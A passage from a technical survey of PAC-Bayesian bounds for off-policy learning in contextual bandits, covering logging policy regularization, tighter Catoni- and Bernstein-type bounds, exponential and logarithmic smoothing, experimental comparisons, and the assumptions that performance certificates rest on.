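Theorem 1 requires the analyst to fix $\tau$ in advance. A second theorem removes this restriction by applying the first to $\tau=\frac12,\frac14,\frac18$ and so on, with a share of $\delta$ for each value. The analyst can then set $\tau$ from the log, for instance at the tenth percentile of the recorded propensities. In exchange, the constants double and the logarithm grows by $\log(2/\tau)$, which is 3.7 at $\tau=0.05$.

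### A prior that generated the data

The logging policy is a valid prior because its parameters do not depend on the logged contexts, actions or rewards. London and Sandler point out that one could even generate the log from the prior $P$ by drawing a rule from $P$ for each context and recording the action that the rule picks.

The argument fails if the logging policy was trained on records that are also used to compute the bound. Suppose a shop trains a policy on its January log, deploys it, and collects a new log in February. The deployed policy is a valid centre for a bound computed on the February records, but not for one computed on both months, because a different January log would have produced a different centre. Sakhi and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by fitting the logging policy on 5% of the training data and leaving those examples out of the log. *Sequential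 Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) develops bounds for data that arrive in rounds, because a bound for a single batch doesn't allow retraining on all the data collected so far.

### From KL divergence to squared distance

To turn the bound into a training method, London and Sandler use softmax policies with random parameters. The logging policy is a softmax policy with known parameters $m_0$. The prior draws $\theta$ from a Gaussian with centre $m_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, and the posterior draws it from a Gaussian with centre $m$ and standard deviation $s\le\sigma$. Both add the same Gumbel noise to the scores, so only the Gaussians contribute to the KL divergence. The previous section's formula for two Gaussians contains the term $\frac d2\left(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right)$, which cannot be positive when $s\le\sigma$. Dropping it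 leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\;\le\;\frac{\|m-m_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+d\log\frac{\sigma}{s}.$$

Only the first term depends on where the new policy is centred, and it grows with the squared distance from the logging policy's parameters. (This is a distance between parameters, and the same distance can correspond to a large or a small change in actions.)

The deployed policy averages softmax policies over random $\theta$, and its action probabilities have no closed form. If every feature vector has length at most $B$, each probability lies between $e^{-s^2B^2/2}$ and $e^{2s^2B^2}$ times the probability under the single softmax policy at $m$. One experiment below has 59,000 records, each with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, so $B$ is at most 28. With $s^2=1/59{,}000$, the two policies' probabilities differ by less than 3%, so a learner can work with the softmax policy at $m$.

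A posterior this narrow makes the dimension term large. With ten classes there are 7,840 parameters, and if $\sigma=1$ the term is about 43,000. At $\tau=0.01$ this alone subtracts 146 from the guaranteed value. Making the prior equally narrow removes the dimension term, but moving the centre by 1 then subtracts 100. If both distributions are wide, the dimension term is small, but the softmax policy at $m$ may no longer resemble the average policy that the bound applies to.

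### Two training objectives

So, as with POEM, the learner keeps the shape of the bound and gives up its constants. The square root in Theorem 1 is the geometric mean of two quantities, $\frac1\tau-\hat V_\tau$ and $2D/(\tau(n-1))$, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. Replacing the root with that average leaves a looser bound without a square root. With $s$ fixed and small, optimizing it amounts to maximizing

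$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{r_i\,\pi_m(a_i\mid x_i)}{\max(p_i,\tau)}-\lambda\,\|m-m_0\|^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\sigma^2\tau(n-1)},$$

where $\pi_m$ is the softmax policy with parameters $m$. London and Sandler call the penalty logging policy regularization. Ordinary $L_2$ regularization, a standard device in machine learning, would penalize $\|m\|^2$ instead and pull the parameters towards zero, where a softmax policy picks every action equally often. Unlike POEM's variance penalty, the squared distance doesn't depend on the records, so training on small batches needs no extra pass through the data.

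The first part of this objective is not concave in $m$, so training can stop at a poor local solution. The second objective replaces each probability with its logarithm:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{r_i\,\log\pi_m(a_i\mid x_i)}{\max(p_i,\tau)}-\lambda\,\|m-m_0\|^2.$$

Since $\log v\le v$, this is still a lower bound, but a crude one, because the logarithm of a probability of 0.01 is −4.6. However, minimizing the negative of this bound is a convex problem, and standard methods are guaranteed to reach the best solution. It is ordinary classification with the rewarded actions as labels and more weight on those that were rarely logged.

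The two objectives also differ in how strongly they reinforce a rewarded action that the current policy rarely takes. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so if the policy gives the action a probability of 0.01, the first objective reinforces it only a hundredth as strongly as the second does. This matters when there are many actions and training starts from a uniform policy, because every action then starts with a low probability.

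The formula for $\lambda$ includes the sample size, but the experimenters chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, training on part of the log and scoring on the rest. This is equivalent to choosing the width of the prior. They tried powers of ten from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$, which for 59,000 records and $\tau=0.01$ correspond to $\sigma$ from about 410 down to 1.3.

Sakhi and colleagues object that tuning $\lambda$ gives up the guarantee, and that the held-out scores come from the same high-variance estimators that the penalty was meant to guard against. In principle, a union bound over six candidate widths would restore the guarantee and add only $\log 6\approx1.8$ to the KL divergence, but this does not help when the bound is already vacuous. The variance problem remains for any method that chooses its penalty by IPS on held-out records.

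### When the logging policy is unknown

Sometimes $m_0$ isn't available. The logging policy may be undocumented, or it may use different features from the new policy, so that its parameters have no counterpart. For these cases London and Sandler propose two steps:

1. Ignore the rewards and fit a softmax policy to the logged actions, with an $L_2$ penalty. Call its parameters $\hat m_0$.
2. Train the new policy with either objective, using $\hat m_0$ in place of $m_0$.

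The prior cannot depend on the data, but $\hat m_0$ does, so we centre the prior on $\bar m_0$, the average of $\hat m_0$ over all the logs that might have occurred. We cannot compute $\bar m_0$, but it is a valid centre because it is a constant. It remains to show that $\hat m_0$ is close to $\bar m_0$.

The $L_2$ penalty provides this. If $\kappa$ is its weight and $c$ limits how fast the loss on one record can change with the parameters, then replacing a single record moves $\hat m_0$ by at most $c/(\kappa n)$. An estimate that no single record can move far stays near its average. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$,

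$$\|\hat m_0-\bar m_0\|\;\le\;\frac{c}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

By the triangle inequality, the distance from $m$ to the prior's centre is at most $\|m-\hat m_0\|$ plus this allowance, and the bound still holds when this sum replaces the distance. With $\kappa=0.01$ and 59,000 records, the allowance is about $1.2\,c$.

The procedure recovers the centre of the prior, but the importance weights still require the recorded propensities. London and Sandler expect that substituting the fitted policy's probabilities may work in practice, but they give no guarantee.

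### Results on image data

London and Sandler made their logs from labelled images. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten categories, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 of general objects in a hundred. In each of ten trials, they trained a softmax logging policy on 1,000 randomly drawn training images with their correct labels. This policy then chose a label for each of the other training images, and the log recorded the label, its probability, and a reward of 1 if it was correct. They tested each policy learned from the logs on 10,000 new images. Expected reward is the probability that the policy picks the correct label. The table also gives the accuracy of always taking the policy's most probable label.

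| | Fashion-MNIST: expected reward | Fashion-MNIST: most probable label | CIFAR-100: expected reward | CIFAR-100: most probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.710 | 0.377 | 0.480 |
| IPS with ordinary $L_2$ | 0.778 | 0.789 | 0.348 | 0.362 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.334 | 0.339 |
| POEM with ordinary $L_2$ | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.349 | 0.364 |
| IPS with logging policy regularization | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.555 | 0.613 |
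| Convex objective with logging policy regularization | 0.798 | 0.831 | 0.614 | 0.627 |
| IPS, logging policy estimated | 0.795 | 0.815 | 0.546 | 0.608 |
| Convex objective, logging policy estimated | 0.798 | 0.831 | 0.614 | 0.627 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the new methods and POEM did not differ significantly in expected reward, and all of them beat ordinary $L_2$ regularization. POEM took on average 25% longer to train than IPS with the new penalty. On CIFAR-100, both new methods performed far better than the logging policy, but every older method performed worse than it.

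The two IPS objectives differ only in whether the penalty pulls towards $m_0$ or towards zero, so comparing their rows isolates the effect of the centre. On CIFAR-100, moving the centre from zero to $m_0$ raises expected reward from 0.348 to 0.555. The convex objective raises it further to 0.614. London and Sandler did not test that objective with an ordinary $L_2$ penalty, so we can't tell how well it would do without the logging policy's parameters.

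The comparison favours the new methods in one respect. They receive the logging policy's parameters, which were learned with full supervision on 1,000 images, while the older methods start from zero and use only the log.

The last two rows complicate this explanation, because there the learner estimates $m_0$ from the logged actions instead of receiving it, and loses almost no reward. Much of the useful information must therefore already be in the log, in the actions that a trained policy chose, including those that earned no reward. The older methods give zero-reward actions no weight, so they can't learn by imitating them. Logging policy regularization lets the learner imitate first and then improve. This is a good reason to use it on CIFAR-100, but the theorem gives a different reason, which concerns the error of the estimate.

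London and Sandler ran two further experiments. In the first, they varied the penalty weight from $10^{-6}$ to 1, and the version centred on the logging policy always beat ordinary $L_2$. With a very heavy penalty, the centred version falls back to the logging policy's reward, and ordinary $L_2$ falls back to that of random guessing. In the second experiment, they scaled the logging policy's parameters down in steps towards zero, which makes its choices increasingly uniform. The advantage shrank along with the parameters because the two penalties are identical once $m_0=0$.

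### Other valid priors

Theorem 1 would hold just as well with a prior centred on zero, on last year's policy or on random numbers. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*, prove a related bound and say of the logging policy as prior that "this is just a choice". Their analysis also shows what makes a centre good. For Gaussian policies, a uniform logging policy over $K$ actions and unclipped IPS, the number of records needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows roughly as

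$$\left(\frac{\|m^*-m_0\|^2+K^2}{\epsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $m^*$ is the centre of the best policy and $m_0$ that of the prior, which need not have anything to do with the logging policy. With ten actions, reducing the squared distance from 100 to 25 cuts the requirement by about 60%. A prior should be close to the best policy, and the logging policy is a good centre to the extent that it is.

London and Sandler found that their penalty did worse than ordinary $L_2$ regularization when the logging policy was worse than uniform guessing. They reply that nobody would have reason to deploy such a policy, and that one can check for the problem by estimating the rewards of the logging and uniform policies from data. In theory, a union bound covers the choice between the two centres and adds only $\log 2\approx0.7$ to the KL divergence.

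A logging policy can have a much higher average reward than uniform guessing and still be a poor centre for the prior. Suppose there are two contexts, A in 90% of rounds and B in the rest, and two actions, one right and one wrong in each context. Let the policy have one parameter per context, the score of the right action minus that of the wrong one. A logging policy with parameters $(3,-10)$ is nearly always right in A and nearly always wrong in B. Its average reward is 0.86, against 0.5 for uniform guessing. A policy with parameters $(3,3)$ has an average reward of 0.95. Its squared distance is 169 from the logging policy and 18 from zero. With $\sigma=1$, the KL divergence is 84.5 from a prior centred on the logging policy and 9 from one centred on zero. The logging policy is the worse centre because it is so confident in its mistakes in B, which its average reward doesn't reveal.

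Another option is to learn the centre from rewards. Flynn and colleagues note that the two-step argument also works if the fitted parameters estimate the best policy instead of the logging policy. They tested a simpler method, which learns the prior from one part of the log and computes the bound on the rest. On simulated contextual problems with 10,000 records, this gave higher reward and a higher guaranteed value than a standard Gaussian prior. The simulated logs came from a uniform policy, so the standard Gaussian was in effect the prior centred on the logging policy. In a problem without contexts and with ten actions, no learned prior beat the uniform one. The KL divergence from the uniform prior can't exceed $\log 10\approx2.3$ there, so a better centre can't reduce it by much.

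A second argument for staying near the logging policy is that the log contains little evidence about actions this policy rarely took. London and Sandler also make this argument, saying that their penalty reduces the variance of the estimate. In Theorem 1, however, the margin depends on the KL divergence from the prior, on $\tau$ and on the estimate. If the prior is centred elsewhere, two policies with the same estimate and the same divergence from the prior have the same margin, even if one mostly takes actions that the log hardly contains.

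In that case, the truncation protects the learner. Aouali and colleagues simulate 100 actions whose average rewards fall evenly from 0.1 to 0.001, with a logging policy that takes action 50 in 95% of rounds. A policy that always takes one of the other actions has an importance weight of 1,980 whenever that action appears in the log. Capping weights at 100 shrinks the policy's estimated value about twentyfold, so the best action appears to be worth 0.005, while action 50 keeps its true value of 0.051. Truncating propensities at 0.01 has the same effect on these policies. A learner choosing among them therefore picks action 50, the action the logging policy takes most often, even without a KL penalty.

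## Can the bounds certify that a new policy beats the old one?

An online shop that has trained a new policy would like to know, before deploying it, whether it will earn more than the current one. London and Sandler's Theorem 1 puts a lower limit on the new policy's value, so in principle it could settle the question. With realistic numbers it can't. Take 50,000 records, propensities truncated at $\tau=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and an estimated value of 0.5. Even at a KL divergence of zero from the prior, the square-root term is

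$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(1/0.01-0.5)\,\log(50{,}000/0.05)}{0.01\times 49{,}999}}\approx2.3.$$

The theorem subtracts this term from 0.5 to get a lower bound on a value that cannot be below 0. At a divergence of 100, the term is 6.7. Even at a divergence of zero, reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 41 million records.

The large number under the root is $1/\tau-\hat V_\tau$, and the theorem is tight only when this is close to zero. With $\tau=0.01$, that means an estimated value near 100. According to Sakhi and colleagues (2023), this would require every logged reward to be 1, the logging policy to have chosen every recorded action with probability $\tau$ or less, and the new policy to choose all of those actions with certainty. But only a nearly perfect logging policy produces a long log of perfect rewards, and it chooses its actions with probability close to 1, far above $\tau$.

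### Guaranteed improvement

POEM and logging policy regularization avoid the problem by multiplying the penalty by a free constant $\lambda$, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Maximizing such an objective can produce a policy worse than the logging policy, as POEM did on CIFAR-100. Tuning $\lambda$ also requires training several policies, each on only part of the log.

Sakhi and colleagues propose to optimize the bound itself. Let $L(\pi)$ be a lower limit that holds for all policies at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guaranteed improvement of a policy is

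$$\mathrm{GI}(\pi)=L(\pi)-V(\pi_0).$$

The average logged reward directly estimates the logging policy's value, $V(\pi_0)$. With 50,000 records, it is within about 0.006 of $V(\pi_0)$ at 95% confidence. The learner finds the policy with the highest $L(\pi)$, using every record and without tuning anything. If that policy's guaranteed improvement is positive, the shop deploys it. Otherwise, the shop keeps the old policy and collects more data.

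To certify an improvement, a bound must guarantee that the new policy's value is higher than the old one's. A non-vacuous bound can fail to do this. For example, a guaranteed value of 0.45 does not justify replacing a policy that already earns 0.5.

### Two tighter bounds

The first of the two bounds in the 2023 paper applies a 2007 theorem of Catoni's to the truncated estimate. Write $D=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. Then, in terms of rewards,

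$$V(\pi_Q)\;\ge\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\frac{\exp\!\big(\lambda\tau\hat V_\tau(\pi_Q)-D/n\big)-1}{\tau\,(e^\lambda-1)}.$$

The learner may choose $\lambda$ after seeing the data without loosening the bound, because the maximum over $\lambda$ is Maurer's inequality for two coin flips in another form. That also explains why the bound is so much tighter. The rescaled loss in the example is $1-0.01\times0.5=0.995$. A quantity between 0 and 1 varies little when its mean is near either end of the range. Maurer's inequality accounts for this at both ends, while the theorem that London and Sandler started from does so only near zero.

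In the example, the Catoni-type bound guarantees a value of at least 0.38 at a divergence of zero and at least 0.17 at a divergence of 100. Sakhi and colleagues prove that this bound is never looser than a slightly sharpened version of London and Sandler's bound, whose square-root term is 1.9 and 6.6 in the same two cases.

The second bound changes the estimator too. It subtracts a constant $c$, called a control variate, from every reward and adds it back at the end:

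$$\hat V_{\tau,c}(\pi)=c+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\max(p_i,\tau)}\,(r_i-c).$$

With $c=\frac12$ (which is $-\frac12$ in the paper's notation, where rewards are negative costs), rewards of 1 and 0 become $+\frac12$ and $-\frac12$. The square of the largest possible term falls to a quarter of what it was, and so does the worst-case variance. The drawback is that truncation no longer errs only on the safe side. Shrinking the weight of a record with reward 0 now raises the estimate, so the bound has to subtract an allowance for this bias. It uses two quantities that depend on the logged contexts and the two policies but not on the rewards:

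$$\mathrm{Bias}_\tau(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x_i)}{\tau}\Big),$$

$$S_\tau(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x_i)}{\max(\pi_0(a\mid x_i),\tau)^2}.$$

For $c=\frac12$, the Bernstein-type bound states that $V(\pi_Q)$ is at least

$$\hat V_{\tau,c}-\tfrac12\mathrm{Bias}_\tau-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}-\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\left\{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(2m/\delta)}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda}{4}\,g\!\Big(\frac{\lambda(1+\tau)}{2\tau}\Big)S_\tau\right\}.$$

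$\Lambda$ is a list of $m$ candidate values fixed in advance, and $g(u)=(e^u-1-u)/u^2$, which is about $\frac12$ for small $u$. The square root accounts for the randomness in which contexts appeared, and the last term accounts for the randomness in which actions the logging policy took in those contexts.

$S_\tau$ is large for a policy that takes rarely logged actions, up to a maximum of $1/\tau$. Suppose the example has a divergence of 100, a list of 100 candidates and no truncation bias. If the new policy takes only actions with a propensity of 0.5, $S_\tau$ is 2 and the guaranteed value is 0.39. If all 100 actions have a propensity of 0.01, $S_\tau$ is 100 and the guaranteed value is 0.10, which is worse than the 0.17 from the Catoni-type bound.

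Unlike in Theorem 1, moving away from the logging policy therefore raises the margin no matter where the analyst centres the prior. However, computing the Bernstein-type bound requires the logging policy's probability for every action in every logged context, not just for the recorded action.

### The first test

Sakhi and colleagues tested the bounds on logs made from four labelled datasets: Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST, and the multi-label datasets NUS-WIDE and Mediamill. They trained a softmax logging policy on 5% of the training data and ran it on the rest. They multiplied its parameters by different numbers between 0 and 1 to get logging policies ranging from nearly uniform to sharply peaked. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the logging policy's parameters, $\delta$ was 0.05, and $\tau$ was one over the number of actions.

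The learned policies draw a random parameter vector for each action from a Gaussian with centre $m_a$ and standard deviation $s$, and take the action with the highest score. The probability of an action then reduces to an average over a single standard normal variable $\epsilon$:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\mathbb E_\epsilon\prod_{a'\ne a}\Phi\!\left(\epsilon+\frac{\phi(x)\cdot(m_a-m_{a'})}{s\,\|\phi(x)\|}\right),$$

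where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A computer can approximate this well, so the learner can optimize the bound for the very policy it will deploy.

London and Sandler's bound never certified an improvement on any dataset or for any logging policy, either with these policies or with their own softmax ones. On some datasets it was vacuous. The Catoni-type bound did well when the logging policy was close to uniform, but on Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST it sometimes failed to certify an improvement when the logging policy was peaked. The Bernstein-type bound with $c=\frac12$ certified an improvement in every setting. It was weakest for nearly uniform logging policies, where $S_\tau$ is at its maximum. For those policies, the Catoni-type bound gave the better guarantee on NUS-WIDE.

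The bounds with the highest guarantees also produced the policies that did best on the test data, so the tighter bounds improved the choice of policy as well as the guarantee.

### Exponential smoothing

Both bounds still truncate propensities, and truncation discards information. With $\tau=0.01$, it treats propensities of 0.005 and 0.00005 alike. Aouali and colleagues proposed exponential smoothing in 2023, which raises the propensity to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

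$$\hat V_\alpha(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i^{\,\alpha}}\,r_i.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the estimator is ordinary IPS. A smaller $\alpha$ shrinks the large weights but keeps them in order. In the simulation with 100 actions, truncation made the learner stay with action 50 instead of moving to the best action. With $\alpha=0.95$, the average estimate is 0.068 for the best action and 0.051 for action 50, so the average estimates are in the right order.

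Their PAC-Bayes bound holds without any limit on the weights, even for ordinary IPS. It is two-sided, meaning it limits how far the estimate can be above or below the truth. They wanted this because a one-sided guarantee can be true but useless, as with "every policy is worth at least 0", which is always correct but doesn't help anyone choose. A two-sided bound also lets us work out how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one.

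### Asymmetric tails

Gabbianelli and colleagues observe that using the same margin in both directions makes it much wider than necessary for underestimates. Rewards are never negative, so each record adds zero or more to an IPS estimate. One record of a rare action, with its huge weight, can push the estimate far above the truth, but nothing similar can push it far below. The estimate falls short only when rewarded records are scarcer than expected, and it can't drop below zero.

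Earlier analyses mostly relied on standard symmetric inequalities such as Bernstein's, which need a cap on the weights. They therefore assumed that the logging policy takes every action in every context with at least some minimum probability. Real systems seldom meet this condition, and if the policy had zero probability of taking even one action in one context, the guarantee did not apply.

The estimator that Gabbianelli and colleagues use, implicit exploration, comes from work on online learning. It adds a constant $\gamma$ to every propensity, much as if the logging policy had explored a little more than it did:

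$$\hat V_\gamma(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i+\gamma}\,r_i.$$

Overestimation is the dangerous direction, and a short argument controls it. For any $z\ge0$, $z/(1+z/2)\le\log(1+z)$. With $w=\pi(a\mid x)/p$ and $z=2\gamma wr$, this gives

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,r}{p+\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{wr}{1+\gamma wr}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\gamma}\log(1+2\gamma wr).$$

The average of $1+2\gamma wr$ is $1+2\gamma V(\pi)$, which is at most $e^{2\gamma V(\pi)}$. Multiplying over $n$ independent records, we get

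$$\mathbb E\!\left[e^{2\gamma n(\hat V_\gamma(\pi)-V(\pi))}\right]\le1.$$

By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds the true value by more than $\log(1/\delta)/(2\gamma n)$ with probability at most $\delta$. The bound does not depend on a minimum propensity, because the logarithm reduces the effect of large weights.

This margin is also the same for every policy. For a finite list of policies, a union bound adds the logarithm of their number, which is again the same for all of them. The policy with the highest estimate therefore has the highest guaranteed value, and the learner can maximize $\hat V_\gamma$ alone. In the PAC-Bayes version, the KL divergence is added to $\log(1/\delta)$, so the learner has to subtract a KL penalty from the estimate. A separate inequality limits underestimation and includes a term for how well the logged data cover the policy.

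### Logarithmic smoothing

The proof above loses something when it replaces the logarithm with a smaller fraction. Logarithmic smoothing keeps the logarithm and uses it as the estimator:

$$\hat V_\lambda(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1\lambda\log(1+\lambda w_ir_i).$$

Sakhi and colleagues arrived at it in 2024 by a different route. They derived bounds for a family of modified IPS estimators and looked for the estimator with the tightest bound. This is a form of clipping when the bound uses only the second moment of the weighted rewards, and the logarithm when it uses all the moments.

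We can also get the bound from the argument of the previous section. The product of the factors $1+\lambda w_ir_i$ has mean exactly $(1+\lambda V(\pi))^n$, so Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1\lambda\left[\exp\!\Big(\lambda\hat V_\lambda(\pi)-\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)-1\right].$$

This bound is always at least as tight as the implicit exploration bound with $\gamma=\lambda/2$. Suppose an action has propensity 0.01 and yields a reward of 1 half the time, a new policy always takes it, and there are 50,000 records. The new policy's true value is 0.5. On typical data with $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$, this bound guarantees a value of at least 0.40, while the bound behind POEM, with weights capped at 100, guarantees at least 0.03.

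PAC-Bayesian learning requires an estimate that is linear in the policy, so Sakhi and colleagues move the policy's probability outside the logarithm. Each record then contributes $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\log(1+\lambda r_i/p_i)/\lambda$. The bound keeps its form, except that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)$ replaces $\log(1/\delta)$.

The table shows how much one record with reward 1 adds to the sum under each estimator when the new policy is certain to take the recorded action.

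| Estimator | Contribution | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | $1/p$ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Truncation, $\tau=0.01$ | $1/\max(p,\tau)$ | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha=0.9$ | $1/p^\alpha$ | 1.87 | 63 | 3,981 |
| Implicit exploration, $\gamma=0.01$ | $1/(p+\gamma)$ | 1.96 | 50 | 99 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=0.02$ | $\log(1+\lambda/p)/\lambda$ | 1.96 | 55 | 265 |

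### Choosing the best policy and avoiding the worst

The 2024 experiments first tested the bounds on existing policies. In one, Sakhi and colleagues compared each guaranteed value with the policy's true value on a dataset of chess endgames. With 256 records, the guaranteed value fell short of the true value by 92% for the bound behind POEM, 37% for implicit exploration and 36% for logarithmic smoothing. With 16,384 records, the shortfalls were 14%, 4.1% and 3.5%.

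Each method then chose among four policies: a poor logging policy, a nearly ideal one, and two learned from the log. With ten repetitions on each of eleven datasets, this made 110 choices in all.

| Choice by highest | Best policy | Better than the logging policy, not best | Worse than the logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS estimate | 75 | 24 | 11 |
| Self-normalized IPS estimate | 85 | 15 | 10 |
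| Guaranteed value, bound behind POEM | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Guaranteed value, implicit exploration | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Guaranteed value, logarithmic smoothing | 86 | 24 | 0 |

Choosing by plain estimates led to a policy worse than the old one about one time in ten, mostly on the small datasets, while choosing by a bound never did. The loose bound behind POEM missed the best policy in 100 of 110 cases, but logarithmic smoothing found it as often as the best plain estimate did. Much of the apparent drawback of pessimism therefore comes from loose bounds.

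### How much improvement the bounds certify

The last of the 2024 experiments tested learning in 200 scenarios, using four datasets (MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replaced Mediamill), five logging policies on each and ten repetitions. In each scenario, the learner maximized a PAC-Bayes bound over the Gaussian policies described above. The experimenters divided each improvement by the largest possible one, which is the gap between the logging policy's value and a perfect value of 1. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) give the averages for all five bounds in their conference slides for *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection & Learning*.

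| Bound | Guaranteed share of ideal improvement | Achieved share |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated IPS, Catoni-type | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Truncated IPS with control variate, Bernstein-type | 21.3% | 33.6% |
| Exponential smoothing | 7.8% | 29.4% |
| Implicit exploration | 24.7% | 36.7% |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 26.3% | 36.8% |

If the logging policy has a value of 0.5, the last row corresponds to a guaranteed value of 0.63 and an actual value of 0.68 for the new policy. This is a large improvement over a bound that subtracted 2.3 from every estimate, and it came from better inequalities rather than more data.

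A stronger guarantee does not always come with a better policy. Exponential smoothing has by far the weakest guarantee, yet its policies did slightly better than those learned with the Catoni-type bound. Implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing learned equally good policies, although one gave a stronger guarantee. These results are averages over logs made from labelled images, with linear policies and at most 81 actions, so they do not show how often the bounds would certify an improvement in a real recommender system.

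Flynn and colleagues reached a similar view in their survey. They used a PAC-Bayes method to learn randomized neural-network policies from logs, and these policies had competitive rewards and nonvacuous guarantees. However, the bounds they tested for bandits that learn as they go were loose.

*Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) improves several earlier bounds by optimizing their free parameter in a new way. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, which is mainly about repeated rounds of logging, points out a weakness in the 2024 result: the variance-like term in its guarantee doesn't go to zero even if the logging policy is already the best available.

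### Does the choice of estimator matter?

Each new estimator came with its own bound, so a comparison between two methods usually changed both the estimator and the bound. To separate the two effects, Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024, *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*) proved one two-sided bound that covers all the common ways of regularizing the importance weights. They then trained policies on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the same learning objective but different estimators.

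Truncation, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing performed about equally well. A fourth method, which shrinks the whole weight $w$ to $w/((1-\lambda)w+\lambda)$, did somewhat worse on average, but every method had at least one setting that reached the best performance. The gains that the 2023 paper attributed to exponential smoothing may therefore have come from its learning objective. The experimenters chose the bound's parameter $\lambda$ from the data, which their theorem does not allow, so the results are evidence about the quality of the policies but not about certificates.

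They also tried a simpler objective with no guarantee, which penalizes the squared distance from the logging policy's parameters along with estimates of bias and variance. It did better than their bound when both used softmax policies, perhaps because random sampling made the bound hard to optimize. London and Sandler's 2018 method, which penalizes only the squared distance, did just as well as this objective. It is apparently still good enough for someone who wants only a good policy, while the newer bounds are for someone who needs to know in advance that the policy is good.

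Aouali (2026) goes further in the doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, arguing that with very many actions, how hard an objective is to optimize matters more than how accurate the estimate is. For softmax policies and IPS-type estimators, gradient ascent on some problems stays stuck at a poor policy for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. The number of poor local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

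The thesis recommends maximizing a weighted log-likelihood instead, for example

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{r_i}{\max(p_i,\tau)}\log\pi(a_i\mid x_i).$$

This is London and Sandler's convex objective without the regularization towards the logging policy. For linear softmax policies, it has no poor local maxima. It is a bad estimate of value because, even with unlimited data and no truncation, a policy that takes actions in proportion to their rewards scores higher than one that always takes the best action. Nevertheless, objectives of this kind beat the IPS-based ones on three recommendation datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and a million actions. They also remained effective when Aouali changed the batch size and learning rate schedule, which could make the IPS-based methods collapse.

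Training this way gives no certificate, but the learner can compute one afterwards from part of the log set aside before training. The trained policy does not depend on those records, so the logarithmic smoothing bound for a single policy applies to them without a KL term. With a million actions, however, the records may never contain the new policy's preferred action. If the logging policy chose uniformly, 50,000 records would contain it 0.05 times on average. Sakhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like all importance weighting, performs poorly when the number of actions is extremely large.

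### What a certificate assumes

The 95% confidence level in a certificate accounts for random variation in the logged data but not for errors in the assumptions, which more data do not reduce.

The recorded propensities must be correct. If the log records a probability of 0.02 for an action that the system took with probability 0.04, IPS doubles that action's estimated value, and a longer log only makes the learner more confident in the doubled estimate. An undocumented change to the serving system can cause this error. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) constructs prediction intervals for a new policy's performance when the logging policy may be unknown, but the bounds above all need recorded propensities.

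The records must be independent, and the contexts after deployment must come from the same distribution as those in the log. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time for one type of visitor and almost never for another. If the second type makes up a tenth of the traffic, the policy is worth 0.86. If a sale or a holiday raises its share to half, the policy is worth 0.48, and a certificate of 0.8 from the quieter month no longer holds. Independence also rules out lasting effects, such as visitors who stop coming back because of what the system showed them. Gabbianelli and colleagues note that their argument extends easily to a logging policy that changes in response to earlier records, but this extension doesn't cover changes in the visitors.

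Finally, the rewards must lie in a known range, and every proof above assumes that $r$ is the quantity to be maximized and is observed directly for each recorded action. If the log records clicks as the reward, the certificate applies only to clicks, even if the shop cares about sales.

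## Does the theory penalize a change in parameters or a change in actions?

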